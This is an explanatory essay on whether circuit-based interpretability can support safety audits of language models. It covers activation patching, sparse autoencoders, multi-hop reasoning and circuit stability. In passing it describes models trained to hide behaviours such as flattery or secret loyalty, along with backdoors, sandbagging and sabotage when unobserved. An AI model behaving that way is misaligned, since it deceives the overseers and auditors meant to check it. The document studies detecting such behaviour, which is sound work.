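# Can interpretability support safety audits if model behaviour is not compositional?

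## What circuits are and what a safety audit needs from them

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. Networks learn these parts in training, and developers can build and sell a network without knowing how it arrives at an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for the field: people understand a network's mechanisms when they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

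Safety auditors could use such knowledge because they have to judge whether a model is dangerous before it does any damage. But most of the detailed explanations researchers have produced cover a single task each. How much these explanations can support an audit depends partly on whether model behaviour is compositional, meaning roughly that what a model does on a complex task follows from what it does on the task's parts.

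### How a transformer works

Today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream works as a communication channel, because a later layer can access an earlier layer's results only through it, and it does no processing of its own.

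Two kinds of component read from the stream and write to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head at one position "attends" to that position and the ones before it, meaning that it assigns them weights. It then reads part of what the stream holds there and adds the result to the stream at its own position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process one position at a time. They consist of neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through a non-linear function. Interpretability researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more closely than almost any other model. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

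The model's activations are the numbers these components produce on a particular input. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Because each component only adds to the stream, a researcher can replace one head's contribution while leaving the other terms of the sum alone, which the experiments below depend on.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

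A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a name having occurred before. The network often represents a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation values. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction.

Individual neurons rarely match features one to one, which makes features harder to find. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained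 tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a non-linear step can filter out much of the interference that remains. The experiment used synthetic data, and researchers still dispute how well superposition describes large language models.

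If features do overlap in this way, finding them takes a special tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers fᵢ(x), most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by that entry's own direction dᵢ and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

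‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them.

Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The missing variance can matter a good deal to performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which running GPT-4 on the reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary reduced its skill at predicting text to that of a model trained with a tenth of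 the computing power.

The entries for Claude 3 Sonnet included features related to deception and power-seeking, which would interest an auditor, but Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a spy novel, so having one doesn't show that the model lies to its users.

### Tracing one task through a model

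To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know which features and components take part in it and how they connect. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or features, and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a small set of these nodes and edges (a sparse subgraph) that is causally responsible for a given behaviour.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit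 of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because it requires the right name to beat every other word as well.

Activation patching is the basic method for finding out which components matter. It runs as follows, with the type of corruption that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend:

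1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word has changed, and the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output saved from the clean run.
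4. Measure how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" moves back towards its clean value.

Written as a fraction, with LD for the logit difference, the effect of the patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0. The effect is then 3.5/7, or one half, which is a lot for one head out of 144. Repeating the procedure for every head produces a map of where the model handles the difference between the two prompts. The map leaves out whatever the prompts have in common. Heads that merely register that a name should come next do the same thing in both runs, and patching them has no effect.

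Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap determines what the experiment can show. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If the right answer requires heads A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B still carries the wrong information, but corrupting either one spoils the answer. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting A does no harm because B still produces the right answer, so only the sufficiency test reveals that A plays a role. A researcher who tests in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

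Wang and colleagues used a finer version of the method, which patches what one component passes to another, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. The main path through the circuit closely follows the simple rule. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary". Patching whole heads one at a time would have found fewer of these heads. When Zhang and Nanda tried it with the name swap above, scoring by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and only one of the three name movers.

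How good is the explanation? The usual yardstick is faithfulness, how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the performance of the whole model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. (They left the MLP layers running, so the figure concerns the attention heads only.)

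That number is less reassuring than it looks. When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads not normally involved in the task took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect they wanted to explain. According to Sharkey and colleagues, later work also found that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual prompts poorly.

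### What an audit has to establish

A safety audit investigates, before or during deployment, whether a model has dangerous dispositions, including ones it hides. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and those conditions may not occur during the audit. For example, a model might sabotage its developer's work only when it has the access to do so and is unlikely to be caught.

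In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for such investigations. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a particular country, and then trained the models not to admit to it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. An AI agent acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then submitting ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

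Real auditors can also test only a tiny fraction of the prompts users might type. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, and current models accept prompts many thousands of tokens long. Sampling would work if the test prompts resembled the prompts that matter, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. A model may have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger. It may also perform below its ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or otherwise behave differently when the situation looks like an evaluation. In these cases, good behaviour on a million test prompts is weak evidence of how the model will behave on the prompts that matter.

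All black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, eventually run into this limit. White-box methods examine the model's internals. They are appealing because the weights are the same in testing as in deployment, so a backdoor that no tester has triggered is still present in them. Sharkey and colleagues say the most ambitious claim these methods might one day support is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. They think weaker claims, about specific kinds of misbehaviour, may be feasible with near-term methods.

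Interpretability tools have had mixed results in practice so far. In AuditBench, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best black-box tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. This counts against using current interpretability tools to find problems. The results don't show whether these tools could help establish that a problem is absent, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour.

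Circuits found with current methods are poorly suited to showing that a model lacks a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the prompts used, and even a small change to a prompt can take it outside that range. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. They had used their knowledge of the circuit to design this change, which counts in the circuit's favour. But the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that the original analysis did not cover.

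A circuit explains how a model does one task on one set of prompts, but a safety audit has to cover everything the model might do. If the model uses different parts for each task, an auditor could study thousands of circuits and learn nothing about the next task. If it reuses the same parts across tasks, an account of those parts might extend to prompts that nobody has tried. An auditor needs to know which case is closer to the truth and what they could responsibly claim in each.

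## Four things "compositional" can mean

People who call a model's behaviour compositional can mean quite different things, and an auditor can do more with some of them than with others. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, observed that researchers had strong intuitions about compositionality but no formal definition that anyone could measure, and proposed one. For an audit it helps to separate four properties:

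- Compositional behaviour: success on complex tasks follows from success on their parts, including when the parts come in new combinations.
- Mechanism reuse: the model uses the same internal part, doing the same job, in different tasks.
- Near-decomposability: the parts of the system interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other.
- Compositional safety: if every part is safe, the whole is safe.

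Testers can observe compositional behaviour from outside, because it concerns only inputs and outputs. Reuse and near-decomposability are facts about a model's internals, so establishing them requires white-box methods.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of compositional behaviour owes much to a dispute about the human mind. Connectionists held that the mind works as a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued against this view by pointing out that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, because a person can learn one phrase without learning any of the others.

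Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by noting that "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" consist of the same words, and that each word contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are an exception. Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share their parts. They argued that connectionist networks had no such parts, although a network could serve as the hardware for a system that did.

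This argument infers internal structure from behaviour, so it relies on there being no other explanation of the behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn said there seemed to be none. For trained networks there are several, so good behaviour on new combinations is weaker evidence of internal structure than an auditor might hope.

Near-decomposability comes from the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in a few hours, but take days to even out between rooms. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

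Heat flows between cubicles i and j at a rate rᵢⱼ per degree of temperature difference. If these rates are arranged in a matrix with cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In such a system, each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other parts only through aggregates such as a room's average temperature. An auditor could study one part closely and summarise the rest in a few numbers. Simon warned that people might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure.

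Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability in nature carries over poorly to neural networks. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches from 1,000 parts. One assembles stable groups of ten parts, while the other must finish a whole watch without interruption or start again. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, so evolution should favour systems with stable sub-assemblies. But training a neural network adjusts all the weights together, so there are no half-built parts to lose. *Simon on complexity* (2013) also identifies non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. In a non-linear system, a weak signal from one part can tip another into a different state, and transformers have many non-linear steps.

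### Two machines that add

A toy example shows how a system can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose two machines add pairs of two-digit numbers, from 00 to 99. One stores every sum in a full table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The other uses a column table of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, one for each pair of single digits with or without an incoming carry. Each entry gives a digit to write and a carry to pass on. To add 47 and 38, the second machine looks up 7 + 8 with no carry, writes 5 and carries 1. It then looks up 4 + 3 with a carry and writes 8, which gives 85.

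The machines give the same answers to all two-digit sums, so testing their answers on those sums can't tell them apart. They differ on three-digit sums because the full table has no entry for a sum like 347 + 538, and covering all such sums would take a million entries. The column table needs no new entries, as long as the machine can repeat its procedure for one more column.

An auditor has to read all 10,000 entries to verify the full table, because checking the first 9,999 gives no information about the last. With the column table, the auditor reads 200 entries and the rule for moving from column to column. If the entries and the rule are right, sums of every length are right.

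Damaging one entry in the full table spoils one sum in 10,000. In the column table, if 7 + 8 with no incoming carry gives the digit 4 instead of 5 but still passes on the carry, the error spoils 155 sums. These are the 100 with 7 and 8 in the units column and the 55 with 7 and 8 in the tens column and no carry from the units. Reuse therefore spreads the damage but also makes it easier to find. A hundred random test sums have a 79% chance of exposing the fault in the column table and a 1% chance of exposing the one in the full table, where a bad entry behaves much like a backdoor.

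The full table has no reuse and can't handle longer sums, but it is perfectly decomposable because its entries don't interact. If every entry is right, every answer it can give is right. Near-decomposability determines whether an auditor can check the parts one at a time, and more reuse means fewer parts to check.

Compositional safety, meaning that safe parts make a safe whole, is a separate property. If the column machine's rule drops the carry, 47 + 38 comes out as 75 even though all 200 entries are correct. Here "safe" just means "correct", but safe parts can also form an unsafe whole wherever the connections between parts matter as much as the parts.

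### Two hard cases

Simon's building can also show what happens when a system reuses its parts but they interact strongly. Imagine that every room consists of identical cubicles and that the walls between rooms are as thin as the partitions. One description covers every cubicle, but nobody can predict the temperature of a room without measuring all its neighbours. By the definitions above, this is mechanism reuse without near-decomposability. (Simon himself listed the two separately, as different reasons why a complex system may have a short description. His example of a few kinds of parts in many arrangements was proteins, which consist of only twenty amino acids.)

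A short catalogue of such parts may be of little use to an auditor. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and about a million groups in all, and in the worst case each group behaves in a way that can't be predicted from its members. Real models have at least some strong interactions. In GPT-2 small, for example, what the backup heads do depends on whether the name mover heads are working. Whether a head like that still does "the same job" depends partly on how broadly one describes the job. If the description has to change from task to task, the tasks share the head, but this doesn't count as reuse, just as an idiom can contain familiar words without using their usual meanings.

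The opposite case is a system with separate parts whose outputs happen to fit together. For example, a machine could learn to add three-digit numbers using a separate table for each column. The units table needs 100 entries because that column never receives a carry, and the tens and hundreds tables need 200 each. Each training example uses one entry from each table, so about 2,000 random examples would almost certainly cover all 500 entries. The machine would then correctly add nearly a million pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

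This is compositional behaviour, at least up to three digits, but the machine doesn't use any part in more than one column. A tester who saw only the answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned one general procedure for adding digits. Four-digit sums would reveal the mistake, because the machine has no table for the thousands and fails on them. So would damaging the entry for 7 + 8 in the tens table. The other columns would go on working, whereas in the column machine the same damage would cause errors in every column. Activation patching applies the same logic to a transformer.

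### How well models combine what they know

*Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early test of compositional behaviour in large language models. It used multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, each of which the researchers could make larger. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Models trained specifically on the tasks did well at the sizes they had seen and failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of solutions from their training data and had not learned a general procedure. Those models are long out of date. Today's models usually write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which makes such problems much easier.

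Researchers test whether a model can combine steps internally by making it answer immediately. They often use multi-hop questions, which chain facts together. "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" takes two hops, one to the friend and one to the friend's date of birth.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of these models recalled single facts 97% of the time but answered 1% of two-hop questions. If it could chain facts freely, it should have answered about 94% (0.97 × 0.97). The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text, in various formats. The best mixture raised accuracy for those people to 76% on questions held out of the later fine-tuning. For people who had appeared only in single-fact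 biographies, accuracy stayed at 1–2% whatever the format.

Karmim and colleagues think that the model had learned associations specific to the people in the two-hop statements, although the 76% alone might suggest that it had learned to chain facts. Their models had at most 774 million parameters and their data were synthetic, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models, but the experiment shows how a test on new questions can suggest a general skill that the model doesn't have.

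A plausible reason for the failure is that, within a single pass, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a model works out the friend's name in layer 8 but looks up birthdays in layer 5. It can't go back to reuse the birthday stored in layer 5, so it needs a second copy in a later layer.

Other results fit this account. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on invented facts, could not combine two of these facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Perhaps ordinary training had already stored the natural facts where the models could retrieve them for the second hop. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models generalised reliably when the second hop resembled their training data and failed when it didn't, even though they knew the relevant fact.

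Large models have still improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals a certain person's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. With the numbers from 1 to 300 added to the prompt as filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 got perfect scores on two and three hops when Greenblatt put tables of the facts into the prompt and repeated them. It could evidently chain lookups, so much of the difficulty seems to be retrieving facts from the weights at the right moment.

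In September 2026, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimated from 24 handwritten prompts that Astra could manage four or five hops, against two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. To answer one question, Astra had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and find the element with that atomic number. Astra always got it right. When Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description of it as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, accuracy fell to 70%. It fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. If Astra knows where Einstein was born, as it surely does, its success on the long question doesn't simply follow from success on the parts. The percentages are rough, since each question was run only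 20 to 50 times.

Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in an early layer is available again on the next pass. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes the same design as a remedy. Looping would be literal mechanism reuse, but Subramani's test recorded only answers, so it can't show whether Astra works this way.

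Multi-hop questions are a narrow measure of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) used 43 benchmarks and expressed the results in human working time. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 50% of questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019 across frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. An auditor learns less from reading a model's chain of thought when the model can combine more steps internally.

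A model can also reach right answers through shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same texts so often that it can answer without working out the year. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, and Greenblatt took similar precautions. But ruling out shortcuts shows only that the model combined the facts somehow. It could still have used a separate mechanism for each kind of question, like the adder with a table for every column.

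Training coverage also seems to matter a great deal in other settings. For image generators, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that training on a wider variety of combinations helped more with new combinations than adding images of the same ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that also required skills missing from the training. Compositional behaviour is a matter of degree, and it may vary between areas within the same model. An auditor who has seen a model combine skills well in arithmetic has little reason to assume it will also do so in, say, planning or deception.

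### Circuit stability

Few studies compare behaviour on new combinations with what happens inside the model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did so by asking whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Instead of sorting connections into those inside and outside the circuit, Sun gave each connection e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model with e disrupted) − L(model intact)]

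where L measures performance on the task, so that c(e) is the change caused by disrupting that one connection. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranked all the connections by score in each and calculated the correlation between the rankings (Spearman's ρ). Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A model's circuit is stable if the correlation is high on average across versions.

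The main experiment used addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with more than 79,000 connections by Sun's count. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, giving 64 versions of the task. If the model worked like the column machine, all 64 should have had similar circuits. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for treating two circuits as equivalent, the circuits fell into roughly five families. For example, sums of two equally long numbers formed one family, sums with a much longer first number formed another, and sums with a much longer second number formed a third.

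The model's mistakes followed the same divisions. Sun tested 1,000 problems per version and found that swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also dropped steeply between neighbouring versions from different families, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven. Within a family, the circuits shared many components and accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

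How much reuse this shows depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 versions belong to a single family, which suggests that some components matter for every kind of addition. At thresholds close to 1, each version is in its own family. Gemma 2 2B seems to fall between the column machine and the machine with separate tables.

A stable circuit isn't always desirable. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions made of "true", "false", "not", "and" and "or". When "not" is the only operator, brackets never change the answer. The model still used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and adding them cut its accuracy by 40%. When the expression includes "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should treat the two kinds differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy held up better. To judge whether stability is a good sign,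 an auditor has to know which versions of a task should be solved by the same procedure. This is easy to know in logic and arithmetic, but much harder for a disposition such as honesty.

These results are correlations from a few tasks and small models. Sun came closest to changing stability directly in a test where Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Letting them write a chain of thought made them more accurate and their circuits more stable, but either change could have caused the other, or the written steps could have caused both. The scores also measure only how much each connection matters, not what it does. A model could use the same connections for different operations in two versions of a task, or run the same procedure on separate sets of connections. Sun acknowledges the second possibility and counts this duplication against a model.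 To establish mechanism reuse, researchers would also have to show that the shared components do the same job each time.

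## The argument that listing circuits task by task cannot cover a frontier model

The obvious way to explain a whole model is to repeat, for every task, what Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification: find the circuit, add it to a list and go on to the next task. The argument against this plan has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety audit has to cover behaviour that nobody has tested.
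2. A circuit explains what a model does on one set of prompts.
3. A frontier model performs a huge number of tasks, most of them rare.
4. Each circuit is costly to find and check.
5. A list of circuits will therefore leave most of the risk unexamined.

The argument's strength depends largely on how fast the list of circuits would have to grow, which nobody has measured for a frontier model.

### Premise 1: an audit has to cover untested behaviour

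Developers and users of large models keep discovering abilities they didn't know about, some of them harmful, even years after training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* gave this as a reason for doing mechanistic interpretability. An explanation that holds only for prompts someone has already tried adds little for an auditor, who could have read the model's answers to those prompts.

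The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that how interpretable a model seems depends on the text researchers use. The post responds to Goodfire, an interpretability company, which had reported that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one of Goodfire's tests, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. But an average over ordinary text could hide large errors on unusual text. The post says researchers should try unusual text such as patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens known to set off strange behaviour, developers' instructions to the model, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's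 behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. The post reports no experiments, so its title remains a conjecture, but the kinds of text it lists closely match what an auditor would worry about.

This standard may be too high for some audits. Engineers certify machines for stated conditions without trying to predict what happens outside them, and an auditor could likewise limit the claim to a stated use. That might work for a model that only sorts invoices. It works less well for a general assistant, because its users write the prompts and some of them deliberately look for prompts that testers missed.

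### Premise 2: a circuit explains one set of prompts

Automated methods for finding circuits usually score how much each connection in the model matters for each prompt. They average these scores across prompts, then keep enough of the top-ranked connections to reproduce most of the model's performance, typically at least 80%. Averaging makes sense if the model handles every prompt in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when the model handles prompts in different ways.

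They first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a sentence such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. On their faithfulness scale, 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches a baseline without the relevant information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. Yet a circuit found from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The faithfulness scores did not reveal that the method had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

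The same thing could happen within a single task. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, indirect object identification could involve three people instead of two. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table shows the combined results for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

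| Task | Variants | Pairs where both circuits transferred | Pairs where only one did | Pairs where neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs involve 272 transfers, of which 100 failed, some by a wide margin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An auditor who had studied only the first kind of question would have found a faithful circuit, but it would have been a poor guide to the second kind, even though most people would call them the same task.

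Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The pairs in which only one circuit transferred are also hard to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, while the circuit for sums of two covered only those. The model may use two mechanisms, or it may use one and need only part of it for the easier sums. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

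One possible remedy is to sort the prompts by mechanism before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues tried this by grouping prompts for which similar connections mattered. In the seven clearest pairs, the groups largely matched the variants, and four of the seven produced circuits that each covered a different variant. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Auditors still lack a dependable way to tell how many mechanisms a set of prompts involves.

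#### Different circuits, same mechanism

Discovery methods can also make the opposite mistake. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task. The model sees a series of random words in which the first five later repeat, and it has to produce the word that followed them the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mix of all four as a control. Three fresh samples for each of these five conditions, in each of the five models, gave 75 circuits.

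The circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models, and in every model two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. A researcher might have concluded that the models use special mechanisms to process rare words.

To test this, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that had appeared in only one. Connections specialized for one band should mainly improve accuracy on that band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Only 1–2% of these seemingly specific connections recurred in all three samples. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the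 time, which suggests that the bands share an internal format. They called the pattern "phantom specialization".

The tests might have been unable to detect real differences, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged the copying and removing MLP layers damaged the use of the memorised table, so the two rules relied on different parts. The same tests then gave a very different result, because connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the main finding more convincing, and a partial replication on subject–verb agreement pointed the same way, but the finding still concerns small models and simple tasks. The study also didn't examine whether the models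 use different features inside the same component.

Makou and colleagues attribute the phantom to redundancy. If a model can send the same information along several routes, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time has to keep one route and discard the others, and tiny differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. Three circuits for the same band in Pythia-1.4b shared only 21–27% of their connections, yet each worked about as well on the others' data as on its own.

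Méloux and colleagues (2025) had already asked whether a circuit explanation is unique, using networks small enough that they could check every candidate. As Makou and colleagues recount, these networks computed Boolean functions, which turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Méloux and colleagues tried finding a circuit first and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. They found several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Researchers can test every possible input to a small Boolean function, so the ambiguity doesn't come from testing too few inputs.

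#### How many circuits does a task have?

Rai and colleagues' results imply that one circuit per task is too few. Makou and colleagues found that 15 circuits per model all described one copying mechanism, which implies that discovery methods return too many. These findings are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed what the model had to work out, such as which of eight objects to retrieve, while Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. Both studies included a task of continuing a repeated sequence, and their results on it agree, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

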